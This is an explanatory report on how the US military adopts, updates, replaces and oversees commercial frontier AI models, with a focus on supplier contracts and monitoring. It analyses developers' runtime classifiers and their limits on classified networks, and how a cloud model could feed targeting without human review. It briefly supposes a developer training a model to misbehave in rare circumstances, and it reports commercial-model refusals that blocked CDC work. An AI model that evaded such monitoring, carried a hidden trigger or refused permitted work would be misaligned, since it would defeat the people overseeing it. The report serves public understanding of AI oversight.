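On 22 September Mazol said the department would extend frontier models to SIPRNet, JWICS and special access programmes, but gave no date. Special access programmes protect some of the most sensitive military projects, and a top secret clearance is not enough to enter one, because each programme approves its own members. Many also keep their data on their own closed networks. A single installation on JWICS therefore can't serve them all, and some programmes may have to repeat much of the procedure for a small number of users.

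As of early December 2026, there had been no public announcement that GenAI.mil had opened on SIPRNet or JWICS. It may have opened there unannounced, since the office has become less open about its work. Vincent reported in November that after the office was renamed the Super Intelligence Office, it removed details of its current priorities and structure from its website, and the leadership page now names only Stanley and Mapes.

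## What support follows installation, and how is a supplier replaced?

Developers of closed models continue to supply engineers, training, testing and new versions after a military has installed their software. Under contracts signed in 2025, four of them also advise the US Defense Department on how to adopt AI. This help makes the models more useful but makes a supplier harder to replace. In February 2026 the department set a six-month deadline for replacing Anthropic's Claude, but the replacement seems to have taken a little over seven months.

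### What the suppliers agreed to do

Most of what is known about this support comes from the contract papers that The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit. They cover the prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and their later amendments. A prototype agreement lets the department try out technology outside ordinary procurement rules. The four companies agreed to build tools that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

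All four agreements have a two-way information-sharing clause. The department can brief the companies on its missions and the threats it faces, and can share its plans for adopting AI and benchmark datasets (collections of test tasks drawn from military work). The companies brief the department on how well their models perform and how they expect the technology to develop, and they comment on its AI strategy. Google also agreed to report on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries" in both classified and unclassified meetings.

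The benchmark datasets are useful for the testing and refinement that the contracts also provide for. A logistics dataset might contain several hundred supply requests with the correct response to each. The developer's engineers run the model on these requests, study its mistakes, rewrite its instructions or fine-tune it, and run the test again. If the developer has seen all the requests, the model can improve on the test without improving in a real supply office. The department can prevent this by withholding some of the requests from the developer, but it has not said whether it does.

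The companies also agreed to teach by giving presentations at technical meetings, and Google was to lead several seminars on "responsible AI". Engineers and policy experts from all four companies take part in tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined situation and decide at each stage what they would do. For example, an exercise might start with a model giving a headquarters a false report of an attack.

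The companies also promised "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they predict what dangers their own coming models might bring. According to the contracts, AI developers have "a clear vision of the next wave" of the technology, so their forecasts can help the department "avoid strategic surprise". There is no public record of how many exercises the companies have held, or whether any forecast led the department to change its plans. Later amendments added more deliverables, but the government blacked out the descriptions.

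### Engineers in military commands

Under OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026, which extended its work to classified networks, the company places forward-deployed engineers within the military to help government employees install and use its system. These engineers "can be deployed to warfighting support settings", which include combatant commands, service components and theatre components.

A combatant command is a headquarters that directs US forces from all the services in one region or for one function. Central Command, for example, runs operations in the Middle East. A service component is the part of a command that one service provides, such as its army or naval forces. "Theatre components" presumably means the organisations that support operations within a region. The clause therefore allows OpenAI's staff to work close to the people who plan and run military operations. They will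 not necessarily be near the fighting, since much of this work happens at headquarters in the United States. The published wording does not give them a part in choosing targets.

OpenAI says these engineers have security clearances and that cleared safety researchers will also be involved. A cleared engineer can look directly at a fault on a secret network. Suppose an agent that compiles a nightly report stops halfway because one database writes dates in an unusual format. An engineer on site can see the failed step and fix it that afternoon, without waiting for anyone to approve an error report for release.

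Like OpenAI, Anthropic reportedly worked this way, with engineers inside the NSA. It is unclear whether Google and xAI have agreed to a similar clause, because The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network contracts when it published its report.

### Suppliers as advisers on their own products

The department wants this closeness because it has too few people who know how to build with the newest models. It told DefenseScoop in 2025 that access to "top tier talent" from companies such as OpenAI was critical for building agentic workflows, which are sequences of tasks that AI agents carry out. When the Department of War announced the awards that July, it said they would "bring in the best U.S.-based frontier AI talent". Anthropic's head of public-sector business similarly listed "technical expertise" before any of the company's products.

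Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects most strongly to the risk forecasts. She told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and that their forecasts so far have offered little evidence. She thinks the companies favour risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. An arms race is a reason to buy more AI, unlike a high error rate in targeting data, which would be a reason to buy less. AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* quotes her as saying that independent assessment of suppliers' claims has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems.

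A developer probably knows more than anyone else about its next model, so the department has good reason to ask, but it is difficult to decide how much weight to give the answer. Four competing companies can correct one another to some extent, since Google has no reason to hide a weakness in ChatGPT. But all four gain if the department adopts more AI, and none is likely to say that a cheaper program or a human clerk would do the job better.

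Ordinary procurement rules limit when a company that helped write a requirement can sell the product that meets it. Prototype agreements fall outside those rules, so any similar protection has to be written into the agreement. The supplier's embedded engineers create a similar conflict of interest in everyday work, because a commander who wants to know whether a model is reliable enough for a task may well ask them, as the people on site who know it best.

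### What the department pays

Each agreement is worth up to $200 million, but the obligation, the sum the government legally commits to spend, is a better guide to what a company will receive. The department first obligated $1,999,998 to each company, or 1% of the ceiling. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists this figure for Anthropic and for OpenAI, whose agreement began on 16 June 2025, a month before the others. EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025) reports the same figure for Google. EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025) names the fourth recipient as AIQ Phase LLC. This must be xAI's contracting company, because its agreement has the next number in the series and xAI is the only remaining winner.

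OpenAI's total was still about $2 million on 31 March 2026, a month after it signed the amendment for classified networks. By then the department had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its recorded value by one dollar. The public record therefore shows no new money for the classified work. OpenAI may have received payment through another contract, such as a cloud provider's, or from a classified budget.

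Two million dollars would pay for about four engineers for a year, assuming each costs $500,000 with overheads, or for six servers at $300,000 each. That can't have covered everything the contracts describe. The companies may accept so little because a successful prototype could lead to a production contract without a new competition. US law allows the department to award one if it chose the company competitively for the prototype and the company completed the project. HigherGov lists OpenAI's and Anthropic's awards as openly competed, so they appear to meet the first condition.

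The award notices describe the agreements as "fixed amount", which normally means the government pays a set sum when the company reaches a milestone, such as a demonstration or a test report, regardless of what the work cost. The notices don't list the milestones.

Customers can also buy training separately. In October 2025 US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks, gave OpenAI a one-year contract for "AI platform training" and, according to HigherGov, obligated the full $3.5 million. OpenAI was probably teaching staff rather than training a model, because the contract has the government's code for computer courses. Poulson points out in *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command* that the $3.5 million is more than the $2 million obligated under the much better-known $200 million agreement.

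Who pays for the computing depends on how the military gets the model. An agency that installs ChatGPT Gov in its own cloud account pays the cloud bill. With a hosted service, the supplier usually includes computing in its price. In the May 2026 agreements for classified networks, suppliers promised "resources", which could include a share of the cost of chips, or could be only software and staff. SiliconANGLE (2026) found that the announcement also did not specify which products the agreements covered.

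### How an update reaches an isolated network

On a public service, a developer can replace a model overnight. On an isolated military network, other people have to install the new version and approve it. Neither the department nor the developers have published the procedure for a particular model, but under the department's general security rules it would go roughly as follows:

1. The developer gives the new weights, and notes on what has changed, to the company or agency that runs the environment.
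2. The operator tries the model on a less sensitive network, with harmless data.
3. The operator scans the files and transfers them to the isolated network, as for a first installation.
4. Engineers install the new version next to the old one and run the same tasks through both.
5. The system's owner reports the change to the official who signed the authorisation to operate. The official decides whether that authorisation covers the new version or whether it needs another assessment.
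6. The operator moves users to the new version and keeps the old one for a while in case something goes wrong.

The operator, the owner and the authorising official can each delay an update. If the model runs on a cloud service that DISA has authorised, DISA may also have to review a significant change.

A small change to a model's instructions can matter as much as new weights. In July 2025 the public version of Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Khlaaf attributed this to an update to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. An isolated network would have protected its users from that update, because nobody could have changed the instructions from outside. But corrections would be delayed too, because a military operator might need days or weeks to get a repaired version approved, whereas a developer can withdraw a bad instruction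 from its public service within hours.

Updates also affect how much a military depends on its supplier. A copy of a model on a government server keeps working when the developer stops sending new versions, but it falls further behind the public models every month. The software around it also changes, and eventually a new chip or security patch may not work with the old model files.

### Who owns the model and what is built around it

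Ordinary defence contracts use standard clauses on the government's rights in technical data and software. In a prototype agreement, the parties can negotiate these rights from scratch. The Intercept's reports on the four agreements don't cover ownership, so it is unclear what rights the companies conceded. The developer of a closed model normally keeps ownership and sells the customer a time-limited licence.

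Rights to fine-tuned copies are harder to divide. Suppose the Navy pays a developer to tune a model on 50,000 maintenance reports. The Navy owns the reports, but the tuned weights still come mostly from the developer's original training. The Navy could have no right to run the tuned model after the licence ends. The developer might also be unable to sell the tuned model to anyone else, because it could reveal what the reports contained.

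Under an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office, agencies must forbid suppliers from training "publicly or commercially available" AI on non-public government data without consent. The memo exempts national security systems, so the military has to get this protection through its own contracts. OpenAI has promised, in very similar wording, not to train its "public or commercial models" on data from GenAI.mil.

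The table shows what a military could normally keep if it changed suppliers.

| What the supplier and customer have built up | Who normally controls it | Use with a new supplier's model |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights of a closed model | The developer | None |
| Fine-tuned weights | The developer and customer, as the contract divides the rights | Usually none |
| Data used for fine-tuning, and test questions | The military | Full, though the new model needs its own tuning |
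| Prompts and agents | The military or its integrator | Partial; someone has to adjust and re-test them |
| Links to databases and user accounts | The military or its integrator | Nearly full |
| The engineers' knowledge of the customer's work | The supplier's staff | Only what they wrote down |

The customer can keep a lot when it changes suppliers if it saved its test questions and knows what its agents do. If the old supplier's engineers built those agents and left few notes, the new supplier first has to work out what those engineers did.

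### The replacement of Claude

Claude was the first real test of replacing a supplier. Until 2026 it was the only frontier model in the Defense Department's classified work, which Emil Michael, the under secretary, later called a mistake. On 27 February, after a dispute over limits on use, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider (Bloomberg Government, *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors*, 2026). The period ended on 27 August.

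One official admitted that it would be a "huge pain in the ass" to disentangle Claude, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). The Pentagon had used Claude in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro. Palantir relied on the model for its most sensitive military work, so it would need a deal with one of Anthropic's competitors.

Some small contractors moved faster. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that within days, ten start-ups backed by J2 Ventures that work with the department had pulled back from using Claude for defence and begun to replace it. Most were involved in large defence contracts and interpreted the requirements strictly.

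Central Command used Claude in the bombing of Iran despite the ban, including for "target identification", according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Intercept cites. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, said in mid-March it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations to other models. On 8 June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

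The department missed the deadline. By 10 September, two weeks later, about 90% of the work had moved, and Michael expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. Vincent quotes him as saying the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". If that means at least two months, Maven was running on other models by early July, a little over four months after Hegseth's order. Michael didn't explain what the 90% measured. It could be a share of systems, users or computing, and the remaining 10% might include the systems that are hardest to move.

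The replacement appears to have finished in early October. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools, about five and a half weeks after the deadline. On 11 October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS that Claude had "already been replaced", with no effect on operations. Stan's *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (2026) reported that the department now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as NVIDIA's Nemotron. A return to Claude was already unlikely because a federal appeals court had upheld the blacklisting on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

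The NSA is a likely exception, because the White House approved its continued use of Mythos. So "replaced" probably applies to Maven and similar systems, but not to every office in the department.

Sankar also has a commercial reason to say the change went smoothly, since he credits Palantir's commercial growth to the ability to switch models. His claim of no operational impact can still be compatible with the official's complaint in February. The department kept Claude running until it had a replacement, so the analysts may have noticed little, while the engineers behind the system had months of extra work.

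### Why re-testing takes longer than switching

Software such as Maven sends a prompt to a model through an API and gets text back. If the integrator has built the system well, an engineer can send the same prompt to another company's model by changing an address, a model name and a few settings. The change can take less than a day once the new model is on the network and has its approvals. Stan reports that people who build applications on Palantir's platform choose their own models.

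However, the new model won't respond in quite the same way. Engineers write prompts by trial and error, and a prompt that makes one model produce only a table may make another add a paragraph of commentary that the next program can't read. Models also differ widely in what they refuse, as FitzGerald and colleagues found with the public versions, so an engineer who replaces one developer's model with another's has to check for new refusals as well as new mistakes.

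Agents make the problem worse because small differences add up over many steps. If one wrong step spoils the result, and mistakes at different steps are independent, then:

chance that the whole task succeeds = (chance that one step succeeds)^(number of steps)

A model that gets each step right 98% of the time succeeds at a 20-step task 67% of the time (0.98^20), while one that gets 96% right succeeds only 44% of the time. A tester who looked at single steps could easily miss that two-point difference, but the people who rely on the second model's finished reports would soon notice that more than half were wrong.

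Testing complete tasks is therefore better. To detect a fall from 67% to 44% at the usual thresholds (95% confidence and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference), a team needs about 70 complete runs with each model. If an expert takes half an hour to check each result, that is 35 hours per model for a single workflow. An organisation with 200 such workflows would need 7,000 hours to check the new model alone, or about four people working full time for a year. It can save time by testing dangerous workflows thoroughly and trivial ones hardly at all, and by using software to check results that have a definite right answer.

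The department has not published what it tested before it moved Maven. The public evidence doesn't show whether it had good test sets ready or moved some workflows first and corrected them as users complained. The second approach would be much more dangerous for a system that helps to identify targets.

Michael's remedy is to have several models available, partly because the leading developer changes so often. This protects the department against losing a supplier only if its important workflows already run acceptably on a second model. Someone has to keep testing them on both models, and on a classified network the spare model also needs chips that are in short supply. Having several models doesn't reduce the department's dependence on Palantir, whose software connected its data to Claude and now connects it to Claude's replacements. If a dispute ended its work with Palantir, the department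 would have to rebuild those connections and re-test the models.

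## Can the developer see or stop what an installed model does?

Anthropic told two courts in 2026 that it could not monitor or stop Claude on classified military networks. OpenAI says it can check how the Defense Department uses its models on such networks because it runs the safety stack itself. Both could be right, since the companies are describing different arrangements, but only Anthropic had to defend its account against an opponent in court.

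### Anthropic's "kill switch" evidence

Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memo justifying Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk, claimed that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, denied this in a sworn declaration in March. AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* quotes him as saying that Anthropic has no back door or "remote 'kill switch'", and that its staff cannot log in to a department system to modify or disable a model. He added that Anthropic cannot read military users' prompts, and that it can supply an update only if the government and the cloud provider, in this case Amazon Web Services, both approve.

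Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with a federal appeals court in April, quotes further sworn evidence that, after deployment, the company cannot "operate or access any classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems". It can influence a model only before the department puts it into operation.

This is technically plausible, since an isolated network gives the developer no route to send commands. Michael's further concern, that Claude might "drift" as Anthropic fed it new data, doesn't apply to an installed copy, because its weights stay fixed. To change the model, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the cloud provider and the department would test before use.

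Whoever runs the servers, whether the cloud provider, the integrator or the department, can still turn the model off. The department told the court in March that it was working with cloud companies to make sure Anthropic's leaders could not make "unilateral changes" to Claude. This may have been only a precaution, or officials may have doubted that the existing controls were enough.

Ramasamy's employer had an obvious interest in his evidence, but the department controls the networks and could have disproved it with a record of a remote log-in or an outside connection. It produced no such record. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, treats Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed and notes that the government had "backed away" from its claim. Judge Rita Lin struck down the blacklisting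 in that order, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. A federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting on 25 September, according to Reuters.

The evidence suggests that Anthropic still has some influence over a model's behavior through training. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial Claude instead of Claude Gov, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A developer could also train a model to misbehave in rare circumstances that testers might miss. At the appeals hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested the court "forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time" and instead consider the model's unpredictability, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting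 in court arguments* (2026). But that concern applies to every developer, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

Anthropic's staff may also see how installed models are used. Michael pointed out that cleared Anthropic engineers could work on these models. Anthropic replied that only the department could give them access and that it would supervise their work. The engineers Anthropic reportedly placed inside the NSA presumably see some of that agency's work with Mythos, so Anthropic's inability to see how Claude is used may not apply to every military customer.

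Another episode suggests Anthropic sometimes hears about operations indirectly. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to one of the department's software suppliers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the record showing whether the executive doubted the model's ability, the legality of the operation or something else. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection. The record doesn't show how the executive knew about the operation.

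### OpenAI's safety stack

OpenAI argues that other developers have "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national security customers and rely mainly on usage policies. The California court's findings partly support this criticism. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Anthropic's usage policy for the department is part of a contract, and the company has no technical means of enforcing it. These limits undermined the "kill switch" accusation, but they also mean Anthropic could do little if the department broke the agreement.

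OpenAI says its arrangement lets it "independently verify" that the department respects its limits, "including running and updating classifiers". A classifier can be used to block an exchange, record it or alert staff. OpenAI doesn't say which of these its military classifiers do. If they can block a request in the middle of an operation, OpenAI is much closer to having an operational veto than Anthropic ever was.

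Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that the news site The Information published. He was criticising a rival that had just won the work his company had lost, and there is too little public evidence to show whether he was right.

OpenAI has not explained where the classifiers run. A secret prompt can't lawfully be sent to OpenAI's ordinary servers for checking, so the classifiers must run inside the classified environment. Cleared OpenAI staff might operate them, or a cloud provider might do so on the company's behalf. An updated classifier would presumably need the same scanning, transfer and approval as any other new software on the network, so OpenAI could not deploy one quickly.

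Updating also requires knowing how people use the model. On its own services, Anthropic revises its classifiers "based on how our models are being used in practice". OpenAI could do the same on a secret network only if cleared staff were allowed to study the records there.

It is also unclear who reads the alerts. Suppose military users send 100,000 prompts a day, the classifiers flag 1% of them, and a reviewer needs five minutes for each alert. Reviewing the 1,000 alerts would take about 83 hours a day, which is the work of about ten full-time reviewers. OpenAI has promised cleared engineers and safety researchers "in the loop", but has not said how many there are or whether reading alerts is part of their job. The department's own staff might read them instead, but then the verification would not be independent.

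Even if OpenAI's staff read the alerts, they may not be able to tell the company much. An alert about a classified prompt probably contains classified information, and a cleared researcher who described it to an uncleared manager could be committing a crime. The department might let cleared staff report a monthly count of violations, a short description it had approved, or nothing. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the department broke the terms, but its executives would first have to find out about the breach.

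The contract may answer some of these questions. The February 2026 amendment that The Intercept obtained has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of its text.

A classifier can also only analyze the text it receives. A request to match names against a list of phone numbers looks much the same whether the government obtained the numbers with a warrant or bought them from a data broker. OpenAI's staff would need to know where the data came from and what happened to the answer, and the prompt may not include either.

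### What Google and xAI agreed

Google accepted less control over its filters than OpenAI says it has. Google's April 2026 agreement for classified work requires it to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, according to The Jerusalem Post. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon* adds that Google has no right to control or veto what the government does.

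Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called these terms "shameful", according to Fortune (2026). A filter is a weak check on a customer that can ask the supplier to loosen it, though the duty to help might at least let Google's engineers learn which filters the department wanted to change. A supporter of the terms might say that Google designed its filters for the public and that the government is better placed to judge what its own staff need. There is no public account of whether Google could refuse a particular request, or whether it monitors use on classified networks at all.

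Even less is known about xAI, which has a deal for classified use. Neither the company nor the department has published any terms on filters or monitoring. The Intercept found no oversight section in the Google and xAI papers it received, but this is weak evidence that the companies' contracts lack one, because the government had not yet released either company's contract for classified networks.

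### The developer's powers under each form of supply

The table compares what a developer can do. The second row is based on OpenAI's description of its own arrangement, and the third on the evidence about Claude Gov. The table has no row for Google or xAI on classified networks because too little is public about who runs their models there.

| Form of supply | See prompts | Filter requests | Change the model | Suspend service | Learn of misuse afterwards |
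|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary service hosted by the developer | Yes, within the contract's limits | Yes | Yes, at any time | Yes | Yes, from its own records |
| Cloud-only deployment with the developer's safety stack | Possibly, through cleared staff | Yes, according to OpenAI | Probably only with government approval | By ending the contract; technical means unknown | Possibly, through classifiers and cleared staff |
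| Closed model run by an integrator or cloud provider | No | Only through refusals trained in beforehand | Only by supplying a new version that others approve | Not for the installed copy, though it can withhold new versions | Only if the customer, integrator or press reveals it |
| Downloaded open weights | No | Only through trained refusals, which the customer can remove | No, though it can publish a new version | No | Only if the customer or press reveals it |

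A developer that is technically able to suspend a service may still not be free to do so. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said would let him compel the company to supply Claude without its restrictions. President Trump then threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was not helpful while the government phased out the company's products. OpenAI could expect similar pressure if it tried to end its contract during a war.

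### Can a cloud-only model power an autonomous weapon?

OpenAI says its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons under the agreement because this "would require edge deployment". The argument is sound for a model that steers the weapon. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 60 metres while it waits two seconds for an answer from a data centre, and an enemy can jam the connection. The software that avoids obstacles and follows a moving target therefore has to run on board the drone.

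However, a weapon can attack a target that it did not select. The department's policy, Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The definition doesn't depend on where the software runs.

Suppose a cloud model reads surveillance reports every ten minutes, ranks the vehicles they mention and lists their coordinates. A second program sends the top five to armed drones, which use their own guidance to attack. If nobody reviews the list, the whole system selects and engages targets without human intervention, even though the language model runs only in a data centre. Delays of a few seconds would hardly matter if the targets were parked vehicles or buildings.

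Much of this chain already exists, with people in it. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the US military relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons for attacking them. Human approval keeps such a system from being autonomous. Removing that step would require changing the software and the orders, but not moving the model out of the cloud.

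A cloud model could also prepare a weapon before launch, for example by turning an officer's spoken order into a flight plan and rules for choosing targets, which a group of drones would follow after losing contact. The department has shown interest in related technology. According to Tom's Hardware, Google withdrew in February from a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms after an internal ethics review.

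OpenAI replies that, besides keeping the model in the cloud, it relies on its classifiers, its cleared staff, existing law and policy, and a contract clause against using the model to independently direct autonomous weapons where the rules require human control. Keeping the model in the cloud helps the other safeguards work, because every request passes through a place where someone could check it. A copy inside a drone might run with no filter and leave no record if the drone were destroyed.

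But the classifiers would have to recognise the problem, and a prompt that asks for a ranked list of vehicles looks the same whether an officer or a program receives the answer. OpenAI could find out more if its safety stack recorded which program called the model, how regularly it did so and whether a person approved each result, but it has not said whether it has this information. The cloud-only condition rules out one kind of autonomous weapon, but OpenAI's confidence about the others depends on monitoring that outsiders cannot examine.

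### The school strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. They killed an estimated 120 children, according to *Anthropic CEO Doesn't Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (Manson and Chang, 2026). Klare puts the total dead at more than 170, most of them students.

The evidence that US forces were responsible is strong. Just Security identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States is known to have used in this conflict. A preliminary US military inquiry also found US forces responsible, and The Washington Post (2026) confirmed its findings with a US official and a person familiar with the targeting. The inquiry attributed the strike to outdated target data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school stood next to a naval base of Iran's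 Revolutionary Guards.

Claude was running inside Maven at the time of the strike, but its part in the strike, if any, is unknown. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. Neither account shows that Claude processed the data on the school.

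Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance at the school, but reviewers would have had little reason to question the target unless they compared these images with older ones. The Decoder, citing a later Los Angeles Times report, says an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. Others missed the analyst's note, and the military's systems did not share the information with one another.

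When Bloomberg asked Amodei in June about Claude's role, he said "we don't know exactly how these models were used". According to The Next Web (2026), he called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" but said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. His lack of knowledge is consistent with what Anthropic had told the courts, but it also means he had no way to check what happened in this case and was relying on the military's general procedure when he said the use complied.

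OpenAI's arrangement probably would not have prevented such a mistake either. If the database listed the school as part of a naval base, a prompt about it would have looked like any other request about a military target, and a classifier would probably not have blocked it. With access to the records, the developer could still have learned whether its model had handled the target and whether it had missed a warning in the data. For Claude, those records might be available only to the department and the companies running the system for it.

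## What limits on use do suppliers set, and do they bind?

The US Defense Department wants the right to use commercial AI models for anything the law permits. It demanded this of Anthropic in autumn 2025 and made it a rule for all its AI contracts in January 2026. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, and the department blacklisted it. OpenAI accepted the department's wording and added limits of its own, most of which repeat existing rules. Even a limit that goes further than the law is hard to rely on, because a federal appeals court ruled in September that the department may exclude a supplier that refuses to drop such a limit.

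### The "any lawful use" policy

In his strategy memo of 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract the department uses to buy AI services. *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Lee, Barna and colleagues, 2026), a note by lawyers at the firm Covington, explains that the department now takes "responsible AI" to mean models without "ideological 'tuning'". The department wants no limits on use beyond those Congress has set by statute.

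Part of the reason is practical. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reported that officials thought it unworkable to argue with a supplier over individual uses, before or after an operation. For example, Emil Michael, the under secretary, told the courts that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the company's limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander under attack can't wait for a company to respond.

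Hegseth also objects on principle. He accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He thinks those decisions belong to the president and the officials who answer to him.

The term matters mainly on classified networks, where the military plans operations and analyses intelligence. In unclassified work, one source told Axios, people mostly want help with PowerPoint slides.

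### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic's rules for the department were already looser than its public ones. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department told the company to remove all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass domestic surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

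Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* gives different reasons for its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The company thinks today's models are too unreliable for such weapons and would endanger troops and civilians, so this objection would lapse if models became reliable enough. It considers mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights, and better reliability would not remove that objection.

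Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael by email that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency could buy phone locations, shopping records and web histories from data brokers, and each purchase may be legal. Until recently, the agency would have had too few analysts to do much with records on millions of people, but a language model could read them all and write a profile of each person. No statute replaces the privacy protection that the shortage of analysts used to provide.

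The ban on autonomous weapons also goes further than the department's Directive 3000.09, which does not outlaw such weapons but requires testing, senior review in many cases, and "appropriate levels of human judgment". That phrase need not mean that a person approves each attack.

Anthropic said that to its knowledge the two exceptions had not affected any government mission. The appeals court later wrote that Claude's restrictions had stopped government users more than once. Both can be true, since in the best-documented case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the refusals came from the commercial model's training and apparently not from either exception.

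### What OpenAI's clauses forbid

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day the department's deadline for Anthropic ran out. It published extracts the next day and announced additions on 2 March. The table lists the main terms.

| Published term | Does it forbid anything the law allows? |
|---|---|
| The department may use the models for "all lawful purposes", consistent with operational requirements and established safety protocols | No |
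| The models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | No |
| They will not take over other high-stakes decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules | No |
| Intelligence work must follow the Fourth Amendment and listed laws, with no "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information | Probably not |
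| No domestic law enforcement, except as the law permits | No |
| No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including with purchased data (added 2 March) | Probably yes |
| No use by the department's intelligence agencies without a new agreement (announced 2 March) | Yes, but it limits who may use the models, not what other offices may do with them |

The weapons clause is much weaker than the red line it is supposed to protect. OpenAI states the red line as "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", without exceptions. The contract prohibits this use only where another rule already requires human control. If the department approved an autonomous weapon under its own directive, without requiring a person to confirm each target, the clause would not prohibit using OpenAI's technology to direct it.

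Department policy is not a statute, and an official who ignores it normally answers only to superiors. Because the clause refers to the policy, a breach of the policy may also be a breach of contract, which would give OpenAI grounds to end the contract.

The original surveillance clause has a similar weakness. It ties the handling of private information to existing authorities, including Executive Order 12333. That order governs much of US intelligence gathering, and a president can amend it without Congress. The word "unconstrained" in the clause also leaves room for monitoring under fairly loose constraints.

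The language added on 2 March is stronger. Its first sentence begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it bans only surveillance that is already illegal. But the next sentence, which the parties added "for the avoidance of doubt", covers the tracking of Americans with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Agencies can often buy such information legally, so the sentence would have little purpose if it banned only illegal conduct. This sentence also addresses much of Amodei's worry about data brokers.

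The addition still leaves gaps. It covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance. If an analyst gave the model every phone location recorded near a foreign consulate and asked it to find foreign agents, the model would process the movements of thousands of Americans, but the department could say that it was not deliberately tracking them. The clause also protects only "U.S. persons and nationals". In intelligence law, US persons are mainly citizens and permanent residents, so a foreign student in Chicago would probably get no protection.

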